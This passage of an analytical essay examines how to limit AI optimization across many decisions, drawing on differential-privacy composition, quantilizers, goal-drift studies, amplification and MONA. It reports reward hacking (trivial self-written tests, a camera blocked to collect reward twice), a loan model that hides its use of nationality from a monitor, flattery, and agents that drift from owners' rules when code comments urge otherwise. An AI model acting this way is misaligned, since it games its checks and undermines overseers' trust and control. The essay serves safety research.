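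With a simple statement of the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimize emissions. Telling the agents to pursue only the stated goal greatly reduced the drift. In another test, the agents pursued a temporary goal first and then had to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, though in the hardest setting it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held.

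Arike and colleagues suspected that agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its responses with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense responses. They consider this only suggestive evidence, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

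In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the portfolio test with newer models. All except GPT-4o mini kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with almost no drift. Each model then took over for ten steps from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted it in all the portfolio tests. In some runs, models invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable stocks from earlier. Most models recovered much better in a second simulation, where they had to put emergency-room patients in order, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

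The drift can have a consistent direction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and one rule to follow, and ran each experiment ten times. In one experiment, the rule told agents to save time by skipping a repeated security check, while comments in the code argued for doing the check. GPT-5 mini broke the rule more and more often, and did so in every run by the ninth task. When the rule required the check and the comments argued for speed, it rarely broke the rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy and security in some experiments, but Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy.

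This tendency is a risk even if extra security checks sound harmless, because anyone who can add a comment to the code could use it to override the owner's instructions. These studies used models from 2024 and 2025 and simple choices between two opposed goals, so the drift rates may not carry over to newer systems or ordinary work. The runs do show that an agent's departures from its goal aren't always random, and that later agents can inherit them.

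### Shared bias and identical copies

Random errors partly cancel because some go one way and some the other, while a shared bias adds to the total every time. Suppose each decision has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 and a bias of 0.05. Over K independent decisions, the total bias is 0.05·K and the random part is typically √K:

| Decisions | Total bias | Typical random total | Incoherent share of squared error |
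|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 32 | 29% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 316 | 0.4% |

The same model looks almost perfectly incoherent in one decision and almost perfectly consistent in 100,000, so incoherent errors on single questions give only limited reassurance about a system that makes many decisions with effects that add up. Random errors can also do serious damage, because some of them, such as deleting a database by mistake, can't be offset by anything the agent does elsewhere.

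Using more copies of a model reduces only the random part. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. Shared errors limit averaging just as they limit majority voting. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, averaging n of them reduces the variance as much as averaging

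n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about 9.9 independent judges, and no number of copies is worth more than ten.

In principle, a mixture of different models would accumulate less bias than copies of one model. Suppose ten models share the 1,000 decisions in the table equally, each with a bias of 0.05 in its own random direction. Their biases would typically add up to about 16 instead of 50. But Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become highly aligned as the models get larger and more capable. If so, using models from several developers may remove less of the shared bias than this calculation suggests.

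## Budgeting optimization with the composition theorems of differential privacy

A bias that is barely noticeable in one decision can dominate the total after 100,000, so a limit on optimization has to track the cumulative effect across decisions. Data privacy researchers already do this kind of accounting. Thomas Steinke of Google gives an example of two disclosures that are harmless separately but harmful together. An employer can see how many of its staff are having cancer treatment. It can't learn anything about any one person from a single count, but if the count rises on the day somebody is hired, it can guess that the new employee is having treatment.

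### The same inequality in two fields

Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding randomness to published results. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010), in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, call a randomized procedure M ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

for every set S of results and every two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's data. With ε = 0.1, nobody's data can make any result more than 10.5% likelier.

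A quantilizer satisfies the same inequality, with its own behaviour on the left, the reference on the right, and ε = ln(1/q). An ε of 0.1 corresponds to a q of about 0.905. The cap covers every event in both fields, so nobody has to specify in advance which events would be harmful.

Differential privacy limits how much less likely a result can become, as well as how much more likely, because x and x′ can swap places. A quantilizer limits only the increases, and it gives many actions no probability at all.

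The privacy theorems compare two databases, but their proofs use only the log-ratio between two probability distributions, so a policy and its reference can replace the databases. The bounds on harm below are derived this way and do not appear in the privacy papers.

### What a hundred steps cost

Under the basic composition theorem, k steps capped at ε each have a total cap of kε. A hundred steps at 0.1 have a total cap of 10, and e^10 is about 22,000. The kε cap is the (1/q)^n bound for chained decisions, written in logarithms.

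Dwork and colleagues proved a better bound for anyone willing to set aside a small probability δ. The probability of any event is then at most e^ε′ times its baseline probability, plus δ, where

ε′ = ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ)) + k·ε·(e^ε − 1).

For 100 steps at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^-6, the two terms are 5.26 and 1.05, so the total is about 6.3 instead of 10.

The saving comes from the steps' log-ratios partly canceling. Each step's log-ratio lies between −0.1 and 0.1, but it can't average close to 0.1, because making some results more likely makes others less likely. Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*, describe the worst case as a random walk. At ε = 0.1, each step goes up by 0.1 with probability 52.5% and down by 0.1 otherwise. After 100 steps, the walk has risen by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation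 of 1. It reaches 10 only if every step goes up, which happens about once in 10^28 runs.

Later proofs tightened the bound on the total. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows that a step's average log-ratio is at most ε²/2, and *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) gives the exact worst case. The table applies each result to the same 100 steps.

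| Bound | Total | Largest factor | Added probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 22,000 | none |
| Advanced (2010) | 6.3 | 549 | 10^-6 |
| With the smaller average | 5.8 | 316 | 10^-6 |
| Exact worst case | 4.8 | about 120 | 10^-6 |

To turn this into a bound on harm, let H be the reference's expected harm over a whole run and L the most harm that a run can do. If every step keeps within the two-way cap, then

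expected harm ≤ e^ε′ · H + δ · L.

If the reference causes a $100 million disaster once in 10 million runs, its expected loss is $10 per run. The basic bound allows an expected loss of about $220,000, and the advanced bound allows about $5,600, of which $100 comes from δ. Both bounds apply to whole runs, so they cover joint harm as well as separable harm.

The 2010 formula helps only when there are many small steps. At these settings, it gives a tighter bound than the basic one after about 34 steps. If a single step may double a probability, e^ε − 1 is at least 1, so the formula never improves on the basic bound, however many steps there are.

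Dwork and colleagues needed the theorem for boosting, which combines many predictors that are only slightly better than guessing into one that is very accurate. Their version reused the private data in every round, so they had to know how fast the privacy losses accumulated.

### Why a quantilizer gets no discount

The advanced theorem relies on a lemma that requires the cap to hold in both directions. A quantilizer doesn't meet this condition because it gives some actions zero probability.

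Steinke points out that the basic bound is exact if every step's log-ratio always takes its highest value. He shows that this can't happen under differential privacy, since the probabilities would add up to more than one. A quantilizer avoids the contradiction because it never does some of what the reference does. With q = 0.9, it drops a tenth of the reference's behaviour and makes the rest 1.11 times likelier. Apart from actions right on the threshold, everything it does has a log-ratio of ln(1/0.9), or 0.105, so no negative log-ratios offset the positive ones. Over a hundred steps the log-ratios total 10.5, so a sequence of actions can be about 38,000 times likelier than under the reference.

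Setting aside a δ doesn't help. The runs that a quantilizer can produce have a combined probability of 1 under the quantilizer and 0.9^100 under the reference. A δ of one in a million reduces the ratio of these probabilities by only one part in a million.

Best-of-n falls in between. For best-of-2, the log-ratio is at most 0.69 but averages 0.19 when draws rarely repeat. Over a hundred steps, the total therefore averages 19, compared with a maximum of 69. A log-ratio of 19 still corresponds to a ratio of about 180 million.

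### Softer rules that earn the saving

KL-regularized choice multiplies each action's probability by exp(U(a)/β) and rescales. If scores range over an interval of length R, the log-ratios of any two actions differ by at most w = R/β. Privacy researchers call this property bounded range. Durfee and Rogers introduced it in *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition* (2019) because it gives tighter totals than an ordinary cap. For k such steps, Dong and colleagues prove a total of

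k·(x − 1 − ln x) + w·√(k·ln(1/δ)/2), where x = w/(1 − e^−w).

With w = 0.1, k = 100 and δ = 10^-6, this is 2.75, which allows a factor of 15.7.

The factor is small partly because the steps are weak. To make the comparison fair, the table below gives every rule the same total factor, 15.7, and shows how much score each one gains. Scores under the reference are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and add up over the run. The second and third rows also use a δ of 10^-6. The rule in the third row slightly shifts probability from the worse half of the actions to the better half.

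| Rule | Gain over 100 steps | Gain over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer at every step | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Exponential reweighting at every step | 0.8 | 8.3 |
| Better half favoured at every step | 1.2 | 12.5 |
| One quantilizer over whole runs | 5.7 | 57 |

Over 100 steps, the stepwise quantilizer beats both softer rules. Over 10,000 steps, it does much worse than they do, because its gain under a fixed total doesn't grow with the number of steps, while theirs grows with the square root of that number. Quantilizing whole runs is better still and needs no δ, but the system must be able to rank complete runs before it acts. The softer rules are useful when decisions arrive one at a time.

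Dong and colleagues also found that bounded-range steps leak more if somebody can choose each one after seeing the earlier results. In the random walk, larger steps up are less likely, so that person can take large, unlikely steps when behind and small, likely ones when ahead. Dong and colleagues believe the difference is small, and the formula above already allows for it. With ordinary ε caps, such choices don't change the worst case.

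### When the reference moves

Concentrated differential privacy bounds the Rényi divergences D_α of every order α above 1 with a single parameter, ρ. A step satisfies the bound if D_α is at most ρ·α for all of these orders. The ρ values of successive steps add up, and a step with a two-way cap of ε has a ρ of at most ε²/2. A quantilizer's D_α is ln(1/q) for every α, so its ρ is 0.105 at q = 0.9. A rule with the same cap in both directions has a ρ of at most 0.0056, about a nineteenth as much.

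In *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Rothblum (2016) also asked how the privacy guarantee changes when two databases differ in k people instead of one. In *Concentrated Differential Privacy: Simplifications, Extensions, and Lower Bounds*, Bun and Steinke (2016) tightened the bound to k²·ρ and showed that adding normally distributed noise can reach it exactly.

Changing a database one person at a time has the same structure as training with a moving reference, where each policy stays close to the one before it. The same rule therefore applies, and k steps of size ρ can end at a distance of k²·ρ from the original. In the earlier example, a hundred steps of 0.01 nats ended 100² × 0.01 = 100 nats away.

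Cancellation explains the difference between k and k². With a fixed reference, the log-ratios of 100 decisions come from separate random draws, so some are positive and some negative. The 100 log-ratios can all be positive when the reference moves, because they all belong to the same action. For 100 steps capped at 0.1, the k² rule gives a ρ of 50, which is useless in practice, so the plain cap of 10 on the log-ratio is the better bound.

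### Running budgets

The theorems so far require each step's cap to be fixed in advance, which doesn't suit a system that decides how hard to optimize as it goes. Rogers, Roth, Ullman and Vadhan dealt with this in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016). An odometer gives an upper bound on the total privacy loss so far, and a filter stops the process before that total exceeds a limit. *DDUO* (2021), which describes a tool for tracking privacy loss in running programs, explains that choosing the caps along the way doesn't weaken the bound under basic composition, but makes the constants slightly worse under advanced composition.

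Deductions from a budget can also be based on what happened rather than on what could have happened. *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (2025) describes starting with a total budget and subtracting the privacy loss that each output caused until nothing is left.

To apply this idea to optimization, a monitor adds ln(π(a)/p(a)) to a running total after each action a, where π is the optimized policy and p is the reference policy. If the next step could take the total above a limit B, the monitor switches to the reference policy for the rest of the run. Every run ends with a total of at most B, so no sequence of actions is more than e^B times as likely as it would be under the reference policy. The bound holds without a δ term or an assumption that the steps are independent.

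With B = 3, the factor is about 20. A rule whose steps follow the random walk described earlier would use up this budget within 100 steps in about 1% of runs. A quantilizer with q = 0.9 uses 0.105 at every step, so it always has to stop after 28 steps.

The monitor needs the probability of each action under both the policy and the reference. Language models supply these probabilities for text, but the probability of a plan produced by a long search is much harder to calculate. The reference must also stay fixed, because each reset of the reference would set the account back to zero.

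### Agents that work in parallel

In privacy accounting, caps don't add up across analyses of separate groups of people. If 100 such analyses each have a cap of 0.1, the total cap for each person is still 0.1, because each person's data enter only one analysis.

The privacy rule for analyses of separate data does not extend to 100 agents just because they work on separate files or for separate customers. The rule compares two situations that differ in one person's data, so only one of the 100 analyses changes. Replacing 100 ordinary decision-makers with optimizers changes all of them at once, and because they act in the same world, their effects can combine, as when factories that keep separate books together pollute a river enough to kill its fish.

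The caps of such agents must be added up, and agents can have separate budgets only if their harms are separable. A regulator could hold 100 factories to a total factor of 20 by setting q to 0.97 for each of them instead of 0.5. The fish would then die about once in 45,000 years, compared with once in 110,000 years under ordinary managers and nearly every year at q = 0.5.

### Setting the limit and keeping the account

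The δs of separate runs add up, so a δ of 10^-6 may be negligible for one run but not for many. A company that runs its agents a million times a day could have one run a day outside the main bound. The basic bound still applies to those runs if every step also has a firm cap, but if the steps only keep to their caps with high probability, nothing limits the harm in the exceptions. Privacy researchers accept a δ partly because one person's data can do only limited damage, and it's hard to say the same of an agent that controls important infrastructure.

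A bigger problem is that an optimizer's guarantee needs a safe baseline. Differential privacy limits only how much the result can depend on whether one person's data is included, which is useful however harmful the result would have been without that data. If optimization can multiply the chance of a disaster by up to 549, keeping that chance below 1 in 1,000 requires a baseline chance below about 1 in 550,000 per run. Establishing this by observation, with 95% confidence, would take about 1.6 million baseline runs without a disaster.

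Someone also has to track how much of the budget has been used. The most prominent use of differential privacy, according to *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025), is the 2020 US census, where a single agency held the data and published the tables. A company could likewise record the log-ratios of its own agents, but nobody is in a position to do this for all the companies whose agents act in one economy. Dividing up a budget also requires a value judgement about which parts of the system matter most, as Steinke says of privacy budgets.

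No published proposal seems to keep a privacy-style account of optimization across many decisions. The closest work limits optimization in a single choice of policy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the weight on the proxy, relative to a KL penalty, as "optimization pressure". It argues that a very capable agent maximizing an imperfect proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information, while a sufficiently constrained agent can still improve on present performance. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies a robot planner that keeps sampling and reweighting possible movements as it acts. The planner can use its weights to check whether it is searching too hard for its learned reward, but it doesn't keep a lifetime total of its optimization.

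*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) does use the term "KL budget", again for one policy, and gives an example of a policy getting worse within its budget. The reference policy splits nearly all its probability between two answers, and a budget of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, is enough to move nearly all of it to either one. The budget limits how far the policy moves, but the learned reward determines which answer it moves toward. Training on human preferences can move the probability to the much less useful answer, because the learned reward ranks that answer higher.

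### Reusing one test set

Machine learning researchers have measured the effect of many small selections against the same evaluator. Developers hold back a test set to see how well a model does on new examples. But each time they look at the score and adjust the model, they select slightly for the quirks of that test set.

In principle, these selections can add up quickly. If 1,000 programs answer a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions at random, the best one scores about 51.6%. But a developer could instead check only whether each program scored above half, reverse the answers of those that didn't, and take the majority vote of all 1,000. The vote scores about 60% on the test but still 50% on new questions. It uses 1,000 bits of information from the test, compared with about 10 for picking the best program.

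Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used differential privacy to prevent this in *The reusable holdout*. Their method compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the test set. It reports only the training score if the two are close, and otherwise reports the test score with random noise added. Each answer then depends very little on any single test example, and the composition theorems limit how much all the answers together can depend on it. In an experiment with random labels, where no classifier's true accuracy can exceed 50%, ordinary reuse of the test set gave an estimated accuracy of about 63%, while the new method gave one close to 50%.

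In practice, developers have overfitted to reused test sets much less than the worst case allows. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared scores on the public and hidden test sets of more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept nearly the same order, and those that had gained most on the old test also gained on the new one. The drop therefore probably came from slightly harder images, not from repeated selection. These developers were trying to build better models, so most of their changes would have helped on any similar test,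 whereas the voting trick raises scores only on the test it is used on.

Selection is more damaging when developers choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on people's votes. Some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, luck would push the best score about two standard errors above the true one. Readers could correct for this if they knew the number of attempts, but the ranking showed only the published scores.

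## Which safety guarantees survive when steps are combined

An optimization budget works only if somebody counts every step. Some other guarantees hold for a chain of any length without a running total, while others hold for each step but fail for the whole chain. Whether a guarantee survives depends on what it requires of a single step.

### Rules that every step preserves

An invariant is a condition that is true at the start and that no step can break, so it still holds after any number of steps. For example, the random traders in Gode and Sunder's auction could not trade at a loss, so no sequence of trades could leave any of them worse off.

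An invariant could also have prevented the loss at the factory whose buyer sent ten orders to a supplier that could fill only nine. If the purchasing software blocks a tenth order to any supplier, that loss can't happen, however hard the buyer pursues low prices.

To write such a rule, somebody has to know about the danger in advance, and the rule has to cover everything the steps share. Suppose two agents spend from one account, and each must leave at least $1,000 in it. The balance is $1,500. Both agents check it at the same moment, and each sees that it can spend $400 and does so. This leaves $700, although each agent followed the rule as far as it could tell. The rule works when payments are made one after another, so if both agents want to pay at once, the bank has to make one wait to check the balance until the other has paid.

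### Failures that add up

Designers can seldom rule out failure entirely, and often have only an estimate of how likely each step is to fail. If step i fails with probability p_i, then

Pr[at least one failure] ≤ p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n.

The chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' individual chances of failing. This is the union bound, and it holds even when the failures aren't independent. If each of a thousand steps fails once in 100,000 runs, the chance of any failure is at most 1%.

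*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) uses the bound to choose among chains of AI agents. In one example, a drone can reach its target through either of two rooms, and a separately trained agent flies each leg. The loss measures how close the drone comes to an obstacle. A safe second leg doesn't make up for a near miss on the first, so the loss for the whole flight is the larger of the two legs' losses. The user sets a risk budget, say 10%, and wants the route with the lowest loss level that at most 10% of flights exceed.

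The method divides the budget among the agents. If the first agent exceeds some loss level on at most 4% of flights and the second on at most 6%, then at least one of them exceeds it on at most 10% of flights. The algorithm tries different divisions and builds the route stage by stage, so it doesn't have to test every route, of which there would be about a million with twenty stages and two agents to choose from at each. When the agents' losses are independent, Shabadi and Alur prove that the result is close to the best possible. For example, if ten agents each have a 1% chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 9.6%, and the bound is 10%.

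The algorithm also tests each agent on the outputs of the agents before it. An agent that rarely fails on ordinary inputs may fail often on the unusual ones that an optimized predecessor produces, in which case adding up the failure rates on ordinary inputs would understate the risk.

Adding up the failure probabilities of the steps misses any failure that belongs to no single step. For example, every factory on a river could meet its own standard in a year when their combined pollution kills the fish. Defining the total loss as the largest of the agents' losses has the same gap, because that total is small whenever each agent's own loss is small.

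### Secure parts in an insecure system

Computer security researchers met this problem in the 1980s while designing systems that handle both secret and public information. One of their requirements, noninterference, was that deleting all the secret inputs must leave the public outputs unchanged, so the outputs can't reveal anything about the secrets. That definition only makes sense for systems whose inputs fully determine their outputs. A more general version, deducibility security, requires that a public observer can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

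*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examines how connecting systems affects their security properties. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, gives an example of two secure machines that become insecure when connected.

Each machine receives secret messages and can send them at any time. After a public stop signal, it announces whether the total number it has received and sent is odd or even. On its own, each machine is secure, because an observer can't tell how many of the messages it received and how many it sent. When two of these machines are connected so that each one's secret messages go to the other and the first machine's stop signal stops the second, both count every message that passes between them. If one then announces "odd" and the other "even",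 an observer can tell that at least one secret message came from outside.

This leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues note that several slightly leaky systems can combine into a very leaky one. They solve this with a stricter property called restrictiveness, which forbids a secret input from changing anything inside the machine that could affect its later public behaviour. The second machine in the example is not restrictive, because one extra secret message just before the stop signal changes its announcement. Any system built from restrictive parts is itself restrictive. The proof uses an invariant. Two runs that differ only in their secrets look the same to the public at the start, and every step preserves this.

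Whether a guarantee survives also depends on how the parts are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback, and gave a method for preserving it when there is. The two machines in the example have feedback, since each sends messages to the other. By analogy, it is probably easier to make guarantees about a line of AI agents that each pass finished work to the next than about a group whose members can all write to one another.

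Cryptographers had similar trouble when they combined protocols. A commitment protocol works like a sealed bid, hiding a value and preventing the bidder from changing it later. A rival who can't read the bid might still copy it and submit the copy. A security definition that considers only one bidder and one auctioneer would miss this attack.

*Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2000) sets out a framework in which protocols stay secure in any environment, even when an unlimited number run at once and an attacker controls how they run. The usual requirement had been that a protocol do as well as a trusted party carrying out the task. In a later tutorial, Canetti explains why the basic form of that requirement is too weak for a protocol that runs alongside others.

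Canetti and Fischlin show in *Universally Composable Commitments* that no two-party commitment protocol can meet the stronger definition in the "plain model", where the parties have no trusted setup.

A quantilizer's guarantee resembles the older definitions because it compares only one decision with the reference. A guarantee designed for composition would have to limit the whole run or the state that the decisions share, as occupancy penalties do.

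### The dispute over amplification

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed building a very capable system almost entirely out of limited ones. In his scheme, iterated amplification, many copies of a weak but well-behaved AI work together on a question that one copy couldn't answer. Developers train a new AI to imitate the group, then build the next group from copies of the new AI. MIRI published Yudkowsky's criticism of the scheme in 2018, along with Christiano's replies.

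Both men accept that a system can behave badly even when each of its parts behaves well. Yudkowsky imagines training many good people to carry out the steps of a computer program by hand. If none of them understands the program, their goodness has no effect on what it does.

He then asks how a group of workers who each live for one day, just long enough to learn algebra, could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. The invention requires calculus, which no worker understands. Either the group can achieve only what its members understand, or it achieves more by running a process that they can't judge or steer. This dilemma is his strongest argument because it applies no matter how good the workers are.

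Christiano replies that specific optimization pressures make systems misaligned. He wants to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in ways that add ability without adding harmful optimization, and repeat. The absence of harmful optimization would then hold at every step. Each new AI would also be only slightly more capable than the last, so the group overseeing it would never be much less capable than it is. He grants that the scheme fails if the combined agents end up collectively running a harmful search. It also depends on overseers that can inspect a weaker AI's reasoning and on ways to find the situations where an AI would behave badly, both of which he considers hard problems.

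*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains how a harmful search could start. An agent that can call on many copies of itself has a lot of computing power, and may use it to search for solutions by brute force. Suppose each of 1,000 copies scores 1,000 plans and passes on its best one, and a coordinator picks the highest-scoring of these. Each copy has done its small task honestly, but together they have chosen the plan that scores best on a proxy out of a million.

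Language models have since become good enough at imitating people to do a lot of useful work. Supporters of amplification cite this as evidence against Yudkowsky's 2018 view that faithfully imitating a good person is "a pretty huge ask". Sceptics reply that giving sensible answers to easy ethical questions was never the hard part, and they still doubt that weak reasoners can divide up work that needs deep understanding.

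The experiments described earlier support Christiano on one point and Yudkowsky on another. The million-move Hanoi run shows that very long chains of limited calls can work once people have divided the task. But agents in some of Shen and colleagues' organizations lost sight of the ethics of the whole project, much as Yudkowsky feared. Those organizations had none of the oversight that Christiano proposes. Christiano described the dispute as being about how far thinking can be divided, and suggested settling it with experiments on simple tasks.

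In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argues that instead of building a single general agent, people can get very capable AI from many services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. A service that designs a circuit and then stops has little reason to gather resources for the future, and people can use one service to check another's work. The argument is most convincing for tasks with a clear end and a testable result. It is weaker as a limit on what many services do together, since the factories on the river also had bounded tasks.

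### Replacing long-term planning with an overseer's foresight

Reinforcement learning normally rewards an agent for everything that follows from an action, so the agent can learn a plan whose early steps make sense only because of a later trick. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this incentive. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, training favours the action a in state s that maximizes

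r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing the action's results. The agent can still learn to act for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a plan earns a high reward through two or more steps, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Such hacking resembles joint harm, except that ordinary training searches for the combination.

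Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on a hidden set of better tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

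In the second setting, a model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. By design, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly in the data, while the applicant's cash flow agreed with that answer only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the decisions depended on nationality even though a monitor found almost no mention of it. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

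The third setting was a small grid where an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. An agent with a long enough planning horizon blocked the camera and collected the reward twice, while the MONA agent pushed in only one block.

These are good demonstrations that the incentive exists and that MONA removes it. But the language models took only two steps per episode, and the researchers designed all three settings to contain a multi-step hack. MONA also doesn't guarantee that a model will never carry out such a hack, because the model may have picked up the tendency elsewhere, for example in earlier training.

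MONA also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it badly. Farquhar and colleagues say that agents trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than those trained ordinarily, and in early 2025 they didn't recommend it for the systems of the time.

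### When the overseer's approval is a flawed proxy

Random errors in the approval were tolerable in the grid setting. Adding noise to the approval meant that the agent needed to plan more steps ahead to finish the task. But even with a lot of noise, some planning horizons were long enough for it to succeed and too short for it to learn the trick with the camera.

Consistent errors in the overseer's judgment are more serious, because MONA still rewards the agent for single actions that look better to the overseer than they are. A chatbot can do this in one reply by flattering its user. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise choosing the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately and combining MONA with other methods of oversight.

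A consistent error can also cause joint harm without any planning. Suppose the factory's overseer approves of low prices and doesn't know about the supplier's limit. A MONA-trained buyer sends all ten orders to the cheapest supplier, because that choice earns the most approval for each order. MONA removes the incentive to assemble a harmful combination on purpose, but the combination can still arise by accident if the overseer doesn't foresee it.

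Basing the approval on results, an obvious way to improve it, brings the original problem back. In one test on loans, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish the task after each summary and used the outcome as the approval. The decisions soon depended on nationality again.

The paper ranks several ways to construct the approval by how safe they are. The safest is to ask whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the job personally, which rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. Predicting how useful the action will be to the agent is less restrictive and still fairly safe. A prediction market might judge better than one person, but its traders could correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning that it came from a trick. The least safe is to run the whole plan in the real world and reward the outcome, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

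### Agents that build other agents

Every guarantee so far assumes that the limited system keeps making the decisions. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds a new agent.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 human programmers asked to automate a job would write a program that maximizes the proxy without limit. Such a program would probably rank near the top by proxy score, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could write one in up to 1 of every 100 jobs. At that rate, the chance of at least one such program in 100 jobs is 63%, compared with about 10% for the human programmers.

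The guarantee for one decision still technically applies. All the damage the new program ever does counts as harm from the decision to write it, so the expected harm is at most ten times that from human programmers doing the same job. But if an unlimited maximizer could do enormous damage, the expected harm from human programmers is already large, and ten times as much may be intolerable.

An invariant would be better, such as a rule that every program the agent writes must be as limited as the agent itself. Enforcing it would require someone to recognize an unlimited optimizer from its code. Demski and Garrabrant add that optimizers can also appear by accident, because a search through a rich enough set of programs may find one that itself optimizes for a slightly different goal. A rule about the programs an agent writes deliberately wouldn't catch these.

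Even if every successor quantilizes, the caps multiply when each one uses its predecessor's behaviour as the reference.

### Comparing the practical choices

The table compares the main ways to limit a chain, using the factory example. Suppose the ten suppliers charge $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $10,000 per order, and an ordinary buyer picks one at random. Wherever the buyer quantilizes, q is 0.1.

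| Arrangement | Average saving over ten orders | Chance that the factory stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary buyer | none | 1 in 10 billion |
| Quantilize every order | $45,000 | certain |
| Quantilize whole ten-order plans | about $16,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Quantilize three orders, then buy normally | $13,500 | 1 in 10 million |
| Quantilize every order, with a review before the last that catches 90% of dangerous totals | about $44,000 | 1 in 10 |
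| Quantilize every order, but never give one supplier a tenth | $44,000 | none |

The explicit rule is the best choice for anyone who knows about the supplier's limit. If nobody knows about it, nobody will write the rule, and a reviewer will have no reason to object to ten cheap orders. Limiting whole plans or the number of optimized steps still works then, but it gives up about two-thirds of the saving or slightly more. These limits therefore make most sense for harms nobody has thought of, and rules and reviews for harms people can name.

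When decisions arrive one at a time, a cap on the number of optimized steps is easier to enforce than a limit on whole plans. A running budget is a more flexible version of this cap.

All these limits depend on a fixed reference. If the buyer quantilizes whole plans each year, using the previous year's plans as the reference, the chance that the factory stops grows tenfold every year and reaches one in ten after nine years. But an old reference can become useless as suppliers and prices change. Resetting it is reasonable if somebody checks the new reference as carefully as the original, because every later guarantee starts from the new reference's risk.

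A review also needs to compare the accumulated result with the original starting point, because a slow decline like the one in broilers' legs is easy to miss from one round to the next. Breeders could reverse that decline, but a review comes too late if the harm is permanent. For irreversible decisions, the limit therefore has to apply before the agent acts.
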